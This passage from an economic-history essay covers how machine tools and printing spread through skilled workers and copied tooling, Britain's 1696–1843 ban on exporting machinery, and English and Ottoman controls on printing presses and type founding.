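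Rosenberg starts with gunmaking, where Thomas Blanchard's lathe of 1818 followed a pattern to carve wooden stocks. Other people soon used the idea to carve lasts, the foot-shaped blocks on which shoemakers work, and a court was still upholding Blanchard's patent against them in 1849. Milling machines, which cut metal with a rotating toothed wheel, made up a quarter or more of the machines in some arms factories by 1880. In 1856, sewing-machine makers took up drop forging, in which a falling hammer shapes hot metal in a die. Arms makers had used forging dies since at least 1827.

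Bicycles came next. The Coventry Sewing Machine Company had already started making them in England when Albert Pope made his first ones in 1878, in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Hartford. Bicycle bearings needed hard steel balls of identical size, which only precise grinding could produce. Toolmakers adapted turret lathes, which hold several tools on a revolving head, to shape wheel hubs, and locomotive works then used these lathes to make crankpins. When demand for bicycles fell, many bicycle makers started making cars. After 1900 the car industry became the largest customer for machine tools, buying 25 to 30% of the output.

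Much of the progress in machine tools thus came from outside the trade, from customers with new problems. Trebat, in *Technological Advance and the “Military-Industrial Complex” in Early America*, puts more weight on one customer, the US War Department, and argues that military sponsorship paid for the basic inventions and spread knowledge of them for decades before there was a mass market for the goods. The early sales of Brown & Sharpe, a leading toolmaker in Providence, Rhode Island, fit this view. According to McDougall (1966), in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, 100 of the 201 machines the firm shipped between September 1861 and the end of 1864 went to arms makers. Trebat's argument is compatible with the idea of convergence, because the government could pay for a method that private toolmakers then applied to making bicycles.

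### What the output figures show

If machine tools spread mainly by copying themselves, we might expect their numbers to grow like yeast in a tank. Robertson's estimates of American output allow a rough check, though they are in the prices of the time and cover metalworking machinery in general, including presses and hammers as well as cutting tools.

| Year | Estimated output, $ million |
|---|---|
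| 1860 | 1.0 |
| 1870 | 2.5 |
| 1880 | 7.5 |
| 1890 | 32.0 |
| 1894 | 11.0 |
| 1900 | 24.7 |
| 1907 | 48.9 |
| 1908 | 20.4 |
| 1914 | 48.9 |
| 1918 | 321.2 |
| 1920 | 225.9 |

Machine-tool output doubled about every six years between 1860 and 1890, though a good shop could build a lathe in much less time. The slump of the 1890s and the fall of more than half between 1907 and 1908 suggest that demand limited output. Toolmakers could have built more machines in those years, but customers were not ordering them. War orders then pushed output up again, and it roughly trebled between 1914 and 1918 even after adjusting for rising prices.

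The growth also came late. Brown & Sharpe took until 1875 to ship its first thousand machine tools, and until 1885 it earned more from sewing machines than from machine tools. By June 1905 it had shipped 23,658 machine tools, more than half of them since the start of 1899. McDougall links the increase to new industries such as bicycles, cash registers and electrical equipment.

McDougall's breakdown of buyers gives some idea of how many machine tools were used to make more machine tools. Up to 1904, about 1,500 (around 11%) of the roughly 14,000 Brown & Sharpe machines with an identifiable type of buyer went to other toolmakers. Most of the rest went to factories making something else. Britain bought more of the firm's machines than any other foreign country, although British shops could build machine tools themselves, which suggests that copying a machine was not always worthwhile for those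 able to do it.

These figures record sales, so they leave out machines that firms built for their own use, and there may have been many. Robertson notes that in the late nineteenth century many Cincinnati firms ordered one lathe or planer from a good maker and then built copies for themselves. No census counted these copies. McDougall's shipment records likewise leave out machines that Brown & Sharpe built and kept.

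The early estimates are also weak. Robertson found that the 1860 census had counted one Philadelphia firm's entire output, worth $205,000, as machine tools, when only $80,000 of it was machine tools. His national totals for 1860 and 1870 assume that Philadelphia produced 30% of the country's output. McDougall had good records from only a few firms and could not tell how typical they were.

### Machines or mechanics

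The workshop lineages suggest that skilled people did much of the work of reproducing machine tools. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda tested statistically how much such people mattered, using the growth of the textile industry in the 41 counties of England. Spinning and weaving machines needed mechanics to build, repair and improve them. If skill was important, textile factories should have grown up where mechanics were already common.

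No census recorded occupations in the 1790s, so Kelly and colleagues used the one from 1851, which lists workers by age. Most men over 60 at that time had begun their apprenticeships in the late 1790s. For each county, the researchers calculated the share of men born there who worked as mechanics and toolmakers in old age, and compared it with the share of all men employed in textiles in 1831 and 1851. They also allowed for wages in the 1760s and access to markets.

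These three factors explain about 70% of the variation between counties in 1831. A county with a 10% larger share of mechanics had, on average, about 20% more of its men in textiles, other things being equal. Low wages also predict textile growth, while literacy, local banks and distance to coal add very little. Gloucestershire led the English woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century but had few mechanics, and West Yorkshire, which had many, overtook it.

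The cause could run the other way, with early cotton mills attracting or training the mechanics. To address this, Kelly and colleagues looked at watchmaking apprenticeship fees between 1750 and 1780, before most of the mills existed. They reasoned that fees would be low where many skilled metalworkers competed for apprentices. When they used these fees to predict the number of mechanics, the link with textiles remained, although the estimate was less precise. They also found that mechanical skill did not predict employment in trades that had hardly mechanised, such as shoemaking and woodworking.

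The study has some weaknesses. Forty-one counties is a small sample. The number of watchmakers, locksmiths and gunsmiths predicts little by itself, which fits poorly with an account that stresses the value of their skills. Kelly and colleagues reply that such men changed trades, so someone who learned from a maker of watch tools might be building factory machines by 1851. This is plausible, but it means their measure of early skill partly reflects jobs that industry created later. Their outcome measure, textile employment, is also only indirect evidence about the making of machine tools.

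Even so, the result fits the history of the workshops. A mill owner could buy a machine, but needed skilled people to keep it running and to build a better one. Mokyr (2021) calls apprenticeship the chief source of technical skill in this period. Britain's Board of Longitude, which gave prizes for improvements in navigation, seems to have understood this. It awarded Ramsden £615 for a machine that marked the scales of sextants, on condition that he train rival makers to build it.

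The number of people a master could train therefore limited how fast a trade could grow. French guild rules allowed an instrument maker only one apprentice at a time besides his own sons, so he might train perhaps three or four in a career. By contrast, dozens of workers passed through a leading London shop such as Ramsden's.

By the middle of the nineteenth century, self-acting machine tools, which moved the cutter without constant guidance, could do much of what had once required a skilled metalworker. British employers used them to replace craftsmen with cheaper labourers. The tools also made a shortage of mechanics less of a handicap abroad, and France and Germany were soon building their own locomotives. Foreign buyers in 1850 still needed people who could test a flat surface and measure a screw, but far fewer than in 1800.

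## Britain's ban on exporting machinery, 1696 to 1843

Parliament passed Britain's first ban on exporting machinery in 1696 and repealed the last in 1843. While Maudslay and his successors were learning to build accurate machine tools, it was an offence to export many of the machines that such tools could make. By the last years of the bans, a Manchester firm could legally sell a French workshop the lathes and planers for building certain spinning machines, but not the machines themselves.

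### What Parliament banned

The act of 1696 banned the export of the stocking frame, a knitting machine. Some frames had already gone abroad, and foreigners were using them to make stockings that had previously come only from England. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, William Gladstone told the Commons in 1843 that legislators had once thought of machine making as "a sort of mystery" that Britain could keep to itself.

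In 1718 Parliament made it a crime to entice skilled workers in wool, iron, steel and some other trades to leave the country. It had reason to worry about foreign governments. John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester, spent several decades recruiting English workmen and collecting tool samples for the French government, according to *On Early Technology Transfer*, published by ERIH, a European network of industrial heritage sites.

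An act of 1749 increased the penalties, and the government later printed a summary of them in The Gazette, its official newspaper, as a warning. Anyone who enticed a worker abroad faced a £500 fine and a year in prison, or £1,000 and two years for a second offence. Anyone who exported tools for wool or silk forfeited the tools and was fined £200. Whoever brought the case kept half the fine.

The law treated the loss of a worker as more serious than the loss of a machine. Frank Garmon explains in *Economic Independence and the Encouragement of Manufactures* that regulators and investors only partly understood textile machinery, and that its makers usually worked from experience instead of drawings.

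Between 1774 and 1786 Parliament extended the ban to equipment for the cotton, iron and steel industries, and to models and plans. In a letter of August 1785, *To John Jay*, John Adams sent Congress the act on iron and steel and copied out part of its list of forbidden tools, which included hand stamps, anvils and presses. Such a list could cover only tools its drafters knew about, so it could not include the planer, which nobody would build for another thirty years or so. In 1843 Gladstone complained that the ban still covered old, clumsy machines and missed valuable new ones.

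### Enforcement

Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, studied enforcement from 1780 onwards using the records of the Board of Trade, the government department that coordinated much of it. He concludes that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite officials' ingenuity.

Garmon, drawing on Jeremy's research, describes some of the difficulties of enforcing the ban. Six departments shared responsibility for it and disagreed about who counted as an artisan, a manufacturer or a mechanic. Exporters took machines apart and labelled the pieces as farm equipment. Customs officers also found parts in bales of raw cotton, but often couldn't tell whether the law covered them. Shippers could also send machines to America through Ireland, where the rules were looser.

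*Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog summary of Jeremy's article, adds that smugglers could insure themselves against discovery. Britain also had few officials abroad who could identify offenders. The consul in Philadelphia was an exception, and once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants could not intercept them.

Workers were no easier to stop than machinery. From 1795 a foreign ship could not sail until a port officer had a list of its passengers and their occupations, so workers travelled under false names or lied about their trades. Samuel Mearbeck, who took his cutlery tools to Boston, wrote home in 1817 that when American customs officers asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath, he quoted a line of verse to the effect that the man who imposes an oath is responsible for it.

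A smuggled machine was of limited use without someone who understood it. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (1973) gives the example of a spinning mule, which could spin fine yarn, that reached Philadelphia in 1783. Joseph Hague could not assemble it, although he had built the city's first known spinning jenny some years earlier. By contrast, when the English clothier Henry Wansey visited a New York cotton mill in 1794, he found about a dozen workmen from Manchester. According to Garmon, the mill's own workshop had made all its machinery by copying British models.

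### The committees of 1824 and 1825

In 1824 a Commons committee associated with the radical MP Joseph Hume recommended letting skilled workers emigrate, and Parliament repealed the laws against it that year. The committee put off the question of machinery exports until 1825.

Its witnesses disagreed about what a foreigner needed to copy a machine, as Jeremy's 1973 article describes. The London engineers, led by Maudslay, thought the French could work from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk thought a copyist needed a full-sized machine, not just drawings or a model. The Manchester millwright William Fairbairn said that the French had obtained English machines but had "failed in setting them to work".

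Jeremy suggests that the two groups were describing different kinds of workshop. Machine makers around Manchester still did much of their work by hand, so they knew how much a drawing left out. Maudslay had precision tools and probably overestimated what foreigners who did not yet have them could do. If so, a drawing was more useful to someone with good machine tools, and exporting those tools would also have made stolen plans more valuable.

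The 1825 committee thought machinery should follow the same rules as other goods. Because many textile manufacturers objected, it proposed that the government keep the ban but allow the export of machines it judged harmless. William Huskisson, the president of the Board of Trade, had already begun making such exceptions. According to Hansard, he admitted in February 1825 that allowing the export of hydraulic presses and some other articles was "perhaps not strictly legal".

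By December 1826 Huskisson had a rule for exports, which he described in another debate recorded in Hansard. He allowed bulky machines that contained a lot of raw material, but refused modern ones that contained little material and owed their value to ingenious design. He disliked having this discretion because every exporter he refused felt wronged.

Licensing produced some odd results. Cookson (1994), in *The West Yorkshire Textile Engineering Industry, 1780-1850*, found in the Board of Trade's records that an agent received permission in 1825 to send 500 power looms to Egypt, although exporters could not send such machines to continental Europe. In 1836 a Turkish minister took home ten models of cloth-making machinery. Unsuccessful applicants often tried again, hoping that the rules had changed or that somebody would be careless.

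### The tree and the fruit

On 16 February 1841 Mark Philips, an MP for Manchester, asked the Commons for a new committee. He presented a petition for free export with 1,960 signatures. The table is based on his account of the law.

| Export | Position in early 1841 |
|---|---|
| Skilled workers | Free to leave |
| Steam engines and mill gearing | Free |
| Tools, including most machine tools | Free, apart from a list in an act of 1833 |
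| Machines for preparing cotton, flax, silk and wool | Allowed with a licence |
| Machines for the later stages, including final spinning | Banned |

Engineers wanted to sell machines abroad, while mill owners wanted to keep the best ones from their foreign rivals. Philips said that he had mostly sided with the mill owners until then.

James Emerson Tennent, who spoke next, said that the "tools" customs allowed to leave freely included planing machines twenty to thirty feet long and lathes that did in a few hours what had once taken weeks by hand, though MPs might imagine files and hammers. The government allowed their export because they made other machines and not goods for sale. Tennent thought this made them the most valuable machines of all. He called them "pregnant with machinery itself" and said that Britain was offering foreigners the tree while refusing to send them the fruit.

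A foreign mill could get a good spinning machine by importing one or by buying from a local builder, and the ban obstructed only imports. Britain's exports of machine tools equipped local builders, who could use each tool to make many machines. After 1824 they could also openly hire British mechanics. The ban also brought them customers, because their best competitors, the British machine makers, could not legally deliver.

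Tennent had seen some of the results. At a machine works in Hamburg, the director, workmen, tools, models, iron and even the coal were English. A technical institute in Berlin displayed the latest English textile machinery, including machines combining inventions that British patent law kept apart. Foreign workshops were starting to manage without English mechanics and to build their own tools. Those tools cost more than the ones made by Richard Roberts's firm, Sharp, Roberts and Co. of Manchester, and were not as good. Still, parts of the continental trade were beginning to pass the NASA team's Fertility Test.

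The definition of a tool was also generous. Mills used cards, which were leather strips covered with bent wires, to straighten cotton fibres before spinning. Workers had once set every wire by hand. A newer machine cut and bent the wire, pierced the leather and pushed the wire through, 300 times a minute. Tennent understood that this machine legally counted as a tool for making cards. He had also heard that officials applied Huskisson's rule about bulk by checking whether a machine had a driving screw one and a half inches thick.

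MPs disagreed about whether the law allowed the export of models. One said it allowed models of every kind, while Philips said an inventor could send one abroad only in secret. Philips added that patents made matters worse, because an inventor could patent a machine in France but couldn't ship it there if the ban covered it. To profit from the patent, he had to open a factory in France or teach a French firm to build the machine.

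### How good were the figures?

Philips and Tennent were arguing a case, and much of their evidence came from machine makers who wanted the law changed. The most reliable figures in Hansard's report of the debate are for recorded exports of machinery, which rose from £60,028 in 1831 to £387,096 in 1840, with exports to Europe rising thirteenfold. These are customs' "official values", which may differ from what buyers paid. They also include all the machinery the government had chosen to let out, so they reflect both the relaxation of the law and its failure.

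Philips relied on one machine maker, whom he did not name, for his estimate of tool exports. The man estimated that in each of the previous few years Britain had exported nearly enough tools to equip eight to ten of its largest machine works for regular use. Even if the true figure was half that, Britain was exporting enough to equip four or five large works abroad each year.

Philips also quoted smugglers' charges from a pamphlet by the machine makers: 10 to 25% of a small machine's value, 40 to 50% for a bulky one, and an average of 25% for all the machinery of a cotton mill. Another MP knew of a company at Cambrai, in northern France, that would deliver any British machine for an extra 25%. But Tennent, who supported the same motion as Philips, put the charge at 50 to 75%. His comparison of mill costs is also doubtful. He said a new flax mill at Ghent had cost £8 a spindle, against £5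 or less in Belfast, but the Ghent mill had room for 15,000 spindles and contained only 10,000. If its cost included the building, the figure exaggerates the price of Belgian machinery.

Cookson's research supports the general picture but not the precise numbers. She finds that British machines were technically far more advanced and much cheaper than French and Belgian ones, and that enforcement gradually broke down in the 1830s. She notes that nobody can count the illegal exports because they went unrecorded. The machine makers' committees of 1841 represented large and medium-sized firms in big towns, while small workshops, a significant part of the trade, expressed no collective opinion.

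Even witnesses who wanted to keep the ban admitted to the new committee that all kinds of machinery left the country with ease, according to a June 1841 report in The Spectator, a weekly paper that favoured repeal. The three witnesses also accepted that an effective law would have to cover everything then free to leave, along with hardware, iron and steel. Two of them were unwilling to go that far, but the third, a Mr Westhead, was prepared to support a system of surveillance.

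### Repeal

The 1841 committee recommended repeal, and two years later Gladstone, by then president of the Board of Trade, introduced a bill. On 10 August 1843 the Commons approved it in principle by 96 votes to 18.

His first argument was that customs officers could not enforce the ban and had said so since 1824. Britain taxed imports and had officers to inspect them, but no general system for examining exports. Ships trading between British ports also gave smugglers cover. Officers sometimes seized part of a machine, but the law then required a public sale. The part was worthless to anyone who lacked the rest, so the owner could buy it back for a nominal sum and export it.

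Gladstone also argued that the ban did foreign mills very little harm. They paid 20 to 30% more than British mills for locally built machines of equal quality. If they could legally import British machines, they would still pay about 10% for carriage and 10 to 15% in duty, so he estimated that they would save 5 to 10%. (This holds only if local machines cost 30% more. At 20%, they would save nothing.) Some opponents of repeal had estimated that machinery made up no more than 5% of the value of the goods it produced. On that basis, repeal would reduce the cost of foreign cloth by 0.25 to 0.5%.

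Meanwhile, Gladstone said, Britain was losing a valuable trade. Belgian makers had exported machinery worth £69,000 in 1834 and £236,000 in 1838, and he blamed the ban for the increase. He gave no source for the figures. He also conceded that 1838 was a year of extraordinary speculation, and the average for the latest five years was only £146,000. He said, too, that machine making always followed manufactures, because builders needed to be near the mills they served. If so, some Belgian firms would have taken up machine building under any British law, which further weakens his argument.

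Charles Hindley, the MP for Ashton, disputed the claim that nobody could enforce the ban. He argued that ports were the wrong place to enforce it, that the government could make every machine maker submit a list of the machines he built, and that workers and neighbours always knew when a machine was going abroad. Britain never tried this approach. The customs evidence therefore shows that a small staff failed to enforce the ban at the border, but not whether inspection at the factory would have worked better.

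### Why the ban failed

Smuggling and emigration undermined the law well before machine tools became important. A ban on exporting lathes would not have prevented the New York mill of 1794, for example. But better foreign workshops made each leak more damaging, because local machine builders could use one smuggled spinning machine as a pattern for hundreds. Cookson cites an English flax-dressing machine of 1819 whose owner kept it secret instead of patenting it, yet identical machines were on sale in France within six months.

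Some MPs thought the ban had created foreign competition. If smuggling added 25% to the price of a British machine, a French or Belgian builder could charge up to 25% more than the British price and still win the order. The ban thus protected these builders as a tariff on British machines would have. By 1841 some of them were selling for less than the smugglers.

The best evidence for this view concerns Zurich. The British government had recently begun to license exports of cotton machinery but not of flax machinery. Gladstone read out a petition in which British machine makers reported what a foreign businessman had told them. The businessman said that competition from Lancashire had since led Zurich to give up making cotton machinery. He also said that buyers there were ready to order flax machinery from Leeds if they could get it without risk, and would otherwise turn to France and Belgium.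 The Belgian minister had also told Gladstone that Belgian makers were losing business in the types of machine that Britain now licensed for export.

The comparison between cotton and flax is useful because the place is the same and only the British rule differs. But the Zurich story is hearsay from firms that stood to gain from repeal. It is also hard to reconcile with Gladstone's estimate that carriage and duty added 20 to 25% to the price of a British machine abroad. For both to be true, Zurich's machines must have cost much more than British ones even after that increase, or Swiss duties must have been much lower. If the story is true, the ability to build machines did not make Zurich permanently independent, because its builders stopped when customers could buy better and cheaper machines elsewhere.

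Foreign machine building can't have been purely a product of the ban, because the Scots became machine makers even though they could legally buy English machinery. When cotton spinning began in Scotland, the mills bought all their machinery from Lancashire. They soon learned to build it themselves, and by 1824 English manufacturers were citing Scotland as a reason to keep the ban on exports to the Continent.

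The export of tools was therefore one of several causes of the ban's failure. It became more important after 1825, when foreign workshops had British mechanics, British tools and a price advantage over the smugglers. But the ban's history is not a good test of whether Britain could have controlled machine tools, because by then the government was hardly trying. Tennent thought it madness to go on exporting machine tools if the ban on other machines continued, but he also thought it too late to stop, because stopping would anger the whole Continent.

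### What the ban achieved

The ban may still have delayed Britain's rivals for a time. The American Economic Association (2017), in an article on the economist Réka Juhász, says that Britain mostly kept its engineers and skilled workers from emigrating during the Napoleonic Wars, and that France struggled to keep up. This is hard to reconcile with Garmon's figure of more than 100,000 emigrants from Ulster to the United States between 1783 and 1812, many of them skilled textile workers. But the two claims concern different destinations, and a worker could reach Philadelphia more easily than wartime France.

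The economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus doubts that the ban did much to hold France back (*The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, 2016). New England faced the same ban, yet its textile industry adopted some advanced machines long before Lancashire did. Juhász's *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* finds that mechanised cotton spinning expanded most in the parts of the French Empire best shielded from British trade between 1803 and 1815, when Britain still forbade the export of the machines. Competition from British goods seems to have held back French spinning at least as much as a lack of machinery did.

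Some machines stayed in Britain because of demand at home rather than the law. Cookson finds that Yorkshire engineers took little interest in foreign customers before the slump of 1825–26 because local mills kept them busy. Early in 1825 Huskisson said that machine makers in many branches could not fill their existing orders for another eighteen months.

The ban raised costs for foreign mills, though probably not by much. If machinery made up 5% of the cloth's value, a 25% smuggling charge on the machinery would have made the cloth about 1.25% more expensive, and a 50% charge would have made it 2.5% more expensive. These figures leave out the cost of waiting for a machine or running a poor copy. In 1826 the MP Edward Littleton said, according to Hansard, that every copy so far sent abroad was imperfect and needed British workmen to repair it.

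Small differences in the quality of machines could matter a great deal. Gladstone mentioned a new factory in Bolton that opened in the depths of the slump of 1841–42, when others were closing, because its machines were slightly better. A law that kept each improvement at home for even a few years might therefore have helped British manufacturers. But by 1841 the Leeds machine maker Peter Fairbairn was telling the Commons committee that foreigners "get all our inventions whether we will or not".

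## Printing: copying type and training printers

Joiners and smiths built printers' presses, since a press cannot make another press. If printing spread by making its own tooling, the cause must lie in the type and the people trained to use it.

### From one punch to thousands of letters

To make type, a punchcutter first carves a letter, in reverse, on the end of a small steel bar called a punch. This takes more skill than any other step. The punchcutter then hardens the punch and hammers it into a copper block, leaving a sunken image of the letter. A type founder fits this block, called the matrix, into a hand-held mould, whose two halves slide to suit wide or narrow letters, and pours in molten metal. The metal sets almost at once, and the founder opens the mould and takes out a piece of type.

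Each stage multiplies the output of the one before. If a punch strikes thirty matrices and each matrix casts 10,000 pieces of type, one carved punch yields 300,000 pieces. When the type wears down, the founder can melt and recast it.

Copying runs in only one direction, because type is too soft to strike a copper matrix and a matrix cannot make a punch. A printer who bought only type could print until it wore out, while one who also owned matrices could cast more. To equip other founders, a shop needed the punches or somebody able to cut them. The smallest unit of the trade that could reproduce itself was therefore a workshop with skilled people.

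Gutenberg himself may not have worked in quite this way. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) mentions a computer analysis of a papal document that Gutenberg printed in 1456. The analysis found hundreds of different versions of each letter, although letters cast from one matrix should be identical. Gutenberg may still have been casting only a few letters at a time, and other printers may have helped work out how to mass-produce them.

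### Printers who trained printers

Good type needed a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and printers kept the recipe secret. When one of his first partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to the man's house to protect his own secrets by taking a press apart and bringing back the parts before the heirs could get them.

The secret of printing spread from Mainz through the people who knew it. Dittmar reports that nearly all the printers who set up presses across Europe before 1500 were Germans, and that most had been apprentices of Gutenberg and his partners or had learned from former apprentices. Two professors at the Sorbonne started the first press in Paris. Some years later, workers from that press opened the city's first commercial printing house, which was, in the terms of the NASA team's Fertility Test, a copy made by a copy.

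Printers who could cast their own type also saved money. For someone who could not, a full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years. Even a printer who could make type had to buy paper and wait for the books to sell, so most needed a financial backer. Some wandered from town to town until they found one.

By 1540, printing had reached more than 200 cities without a manual, even though a press can print instructions for printing. The earliest known published account of how to cast type, Vannoccio Biringuccio's *Pirotechnia*, appeared that year, about ninety years after the first press. The printers who could have written a manual earlier had good reason not to.

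Dittmar suggests that published instructions mattered later. Among German-speaking cities that still had no press in 1517, those near Mainz were no more likely than others to get one by 1600, as we would expect if the technique was no longer secret. But this could also be because many of the cities near Mainz that were likelier to get a press already had one by 1517, and because printers had been training apprentices for two generations.

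### What the city data show

Dittmar combined a British Library catalogue of books printed before 1501 with two histories of printing, and found that 205 of 1,811 European cities had presses by 1500. The number of cities with presses had grown from one to 205 in fifty years, doubling about every six and a half years on average. Yet 40 of the 100 largest cities had no press, including important ports such as Marseilles and Bordeaux.

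The price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, then declined much more slowly until 1800. From 1500 to 1800, printers kept making more of their tools but hardly improved them, unlike the machine builders of Maudslay's time.

The study is mainly about the effect of printing on cities. Cities that had a press by 1500 grew 60% faster over the following century than otherwise similar cities, though they had grown no faster beforehand. This comparison can't establish whether printing caused the growth, because printers may have chosen cities with good prospects.

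Dittmar addresses the problem by using distance from Mainz. Cities close to Mainz were more likely to get a press early, and Dittmar argues that being close gave them no other advantage. If so, any link between distance and later growth must come from printing. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument.

The calculation covers 410 cities and allows for size, location, ports, rivers and political institutions. For each unit of distance, measured in logarithms, the probability of an early press fell by 0.06 and growth between 1500 and 1600 fell by 0.03. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of a press:

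0.03 / 0.06 = 0.5

The unrounded figures give 0.58. Since growth is also in logarithms, a city with an early press ended the century about 1.78 (e^0.58) times as large as it would otherwise have been. In Dittmar's simpler comparisons, the advantage is nearer 20 percentage points, and most of it went to ports.

As a check, Dittmar repeated the exercise with distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none gave a significant result. Distance from Mainz also had no significant link with growth between 1400 and 1500, before printing could have had much effect. This second check is less reassuring than it sounds, because the estimate for the earlier century (−0.05) is larger in magnitude than the one for the later century (−0.03) and is not significant only because it is so imprecise.

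The more useful finding about the spread of printing is that distance from Mainz affected it. A craft that travelled with trained people would spread this way. But distance also made it more expensive to move equipment and find customers, so the pattern doesn't isolate the effect of skill. The study also doesn't include a similar technology that could not multiply its own tools, so it can't show whether type casting made printing spread faster or whether people simply wanted cheap books.

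*New media, firms, ideas, and growth* (Dittmar, 2013) suggests that skill eventually stopped being the main constraint. It tracks more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities between 1450 and 1600. When the head of a firm died early, that firm's output fell sharply, but the city's total output rose as new firms entered and rivals printed more. Trained printers seem to have been ready to take up the work when they had the opportunity.

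Early printers also met little official resistance. According to Dittmar, printing fell outside the existing guild rules, and scribes, princes and the Church did not oppose it. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, disagree about Paris, where they say the scribes' guild delayed the press for twenty years. That would date the first Paris press to about 1470, but the average city in Dittmar's data that had a press by 1500 got it in 1476, so the press might have reached Paris nearly as late without a scribes' guild.

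### England's controls on tooling

English governments wanted to control what people printed, and over time also tried to control the equipment. The Court of Star Chamber, in effect the royal council sitting as a court, issued major decrees on printing in 1586 and 1637. It left much of the enforcement to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, binders and booksellers.

*Law and the Regulation of Communications Technologies* (Harvey, 2005) describes how the decree of 1586 confined printing to London, apart from one press each at Oxford and Cambridge. Owners had to report every press to the Stationers' Company, and nobody could set up a new one until the number of printers had fallen. The Company's officers could search any workshop and destroy illegal equipment by melting it, sawing it up or battering it at a smith's forge. They then had to return the remains to the owner within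 three months, so an offender who could cast type got back the metal to make more.

The 1586 decree did not mention type founders. *The Star Chamber Founders, and the London Polyglot* (2011) infers that most printers stopped casting their own type sometime between 1586 and 1637. The Company was already watching the new trade by 1597, when it made one founder, Benjamin Simpson, sign a £40 bond not to deliver type without first telling its officers. In 1622 it demanded similar bonds from the founders as a group.

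This change made type easier to control, because the authorities had no supplier to watch while each printing house cast its own. Once printers bought their type from a few specialists, the ordinary shop depended on outside suppliers, though the trade as a whole still made all the type it needed.

The decree of July 1637 went much further. Its 33 clauses, printed in Rushworth's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*, covered almost everything a new printing house needed.

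| What a new shop needed | Rule in the 1637 decree |
|---|---|
| A master printer | Twenty allowed, all named, besides the royal and university printers |
| Presses | Two per printer, or three for past heads of the Company |
| A frame and ironwork | Joiners, carpenters and smiths must first tell the Company who the customer is |
| Type | Four founders allowed, who must also name their customers |
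| Trained printers | One to three apprentices per master, depending on rank |
| Trained founders | Two apprentices per master |
| Premises | Landlords must notify the Company before letting a room for printing |

Twenty printers with two or three presses each could have 40 to 60 presses in all. London's printers had owned 53 in 1583, so the decree would have kept the trade at roughly its size half a century earlier. It limited the training of typefounders even more tightly. If founders' apprentices served seven years, as was usual in the book trades, four masters with two apprentices each could train little more than one new founder a year.

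One clause dealt with printers who were already trained. The court blamed much of the "secret Printing in Corners" on journeymen, qualified workers without their own shops, who could not find regular work. They knew how to run a press and, without a job, had good reason to start one. The court ordered the Company to find them places and required masters to take them on, even masters who didn't need the help. Anyone who started a press without permission faced the pillory and a whipping through the streets of London.

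Harvey, a New Zealand judge, calls the rules on press makers and type founders "technology regulation" and considers them the first in England to address what was new about print. Earlier rules mainly concerned the content of books and followed a system the Church had designed in 1407 for manuscripts. Limiting presses and type would limit the volume of printing, which would give the censors time to read it.

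Both the government and the master printers wanted this. Star Chamber had first limited the number of masters to twenty in 1615, after they complained that there were too many presses. Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* (2008) describes the 1637 decree as the high point of the Company's power over the book trade, and quotes the view that almost everything new in it served the monopolies of London stationers. Clegg's *The printers and press control in the 1630s* (2009) notes that historians still disagree about the decree's origin and purpose. In any case, established printers gained from a rule that kept out competitors. The machine makers of 1841, by contrast, lost business because of the export ban and campaigned to end it.

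### Did the limits hold?

Harvey judges the whole effort to control printing before 1641 a failure, but controls on equipment worked better than controls on content. London had 23 printing houses in 1583. In 1615 the number of master printers was limited to twenty. There were 23 in 1634 and 21, in nineteen establishments, in 1636. The number of shops fell slightly over about fifty years, while London grew a great deal. These counts leave out secret presses, whose number nobody knows.

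Control of content was much weaker. In 1596 the authorities had approved only about 15% of the books printed. In the 1620s about half of all books did not appear in the Company's register, although its rules required registration. Approval also meant little if the censor was lazy. One of the archbishop's chaplains licensed William Prynne's *Histrio-mastix* after reading sixty pages, and Prynne later lost both ears for writing it.

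A single press could cause the authorities a lot of trouble if its owners kept moving it. Between October 1588 and August 1589, printers working for the anonymous author "Martin Marprelate" issued attacks on the bishops from hiding places around England. They started near Kingston, moved to a country house in Northamptonshire and eventually reached Manchester. The authorities caught them there, but only after a mishap.

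Foreign printing was a more serious gap. Between 1602 and 1640, presses abroad produced about 600 books for English readers, and the Company's register records action against imports only nine times. Officials could inspect joiners' workshops in London but had no power over those in Amsterdam. The 1637 decree therefore banned imports of books in English and required importers to land all other books at London.

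### After Star Chamber

The new system lasted four years. In July 1641 the Long Parliament, then in conflict with Charles I, abolished Star Chamber and the High Commission, the Church court that helped enforce the decree. Printing expanded at once. The London bookseller George Thomason tried to collect everything published during the upheaval, and by 1661 he had about 22,000 items, mostly pamphlets and news-sheets.

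Parliament soon passed its own measures against unlicensed printing, in 1643, 1647 and 1649, but the number of printers continued to grow. Roger L'Estrange, whom Charles II put in charge of policing the press, estimated in 1663 that London had about sixty master printers, nearly three times the number in 1636. L'Estrange was arguing for stricter control, so he had reason to stress the size of the problem.

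The Licensing Act of 1662 revived much of the 1637 decree, which Deazley calls its blueprint. It set the same targets of twenty master printers and four founders, to be reached as existing ones died or left the trade. It also confined printing to London, York and the two universities. Parliament let the Act lapse in 1679, revived it in 1685 and allowed it to expire for good in May 1695.

Printers then began opening shops in the provinces, where the law had forbidden printing almost everywhere. The first opened in Bristol the same year. In 1724 the printer Samuel Negus gave the government a list of 75 printing houses in and around London and 28 elsewhere. London had therefore gained only about fifteen since L'Estrange's estimate, and the larger change was in the provinces.

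### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Printers worked in Istanbul, the Ottoman capital, for more than two centuries before anyone there opened a press for books in Arabic script, the script used for Ottoman Turkish. Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal had a press in the city by 1493, and Armenians had one in the 1560s. Presses in Italy could print Arabic by the sixteenth century. The first officially approved press for Ottoman Turkish, run by the Hungarian-born convert İbrahim Müteferrika, received its permit only in 1727 and issued its first book in 1729.

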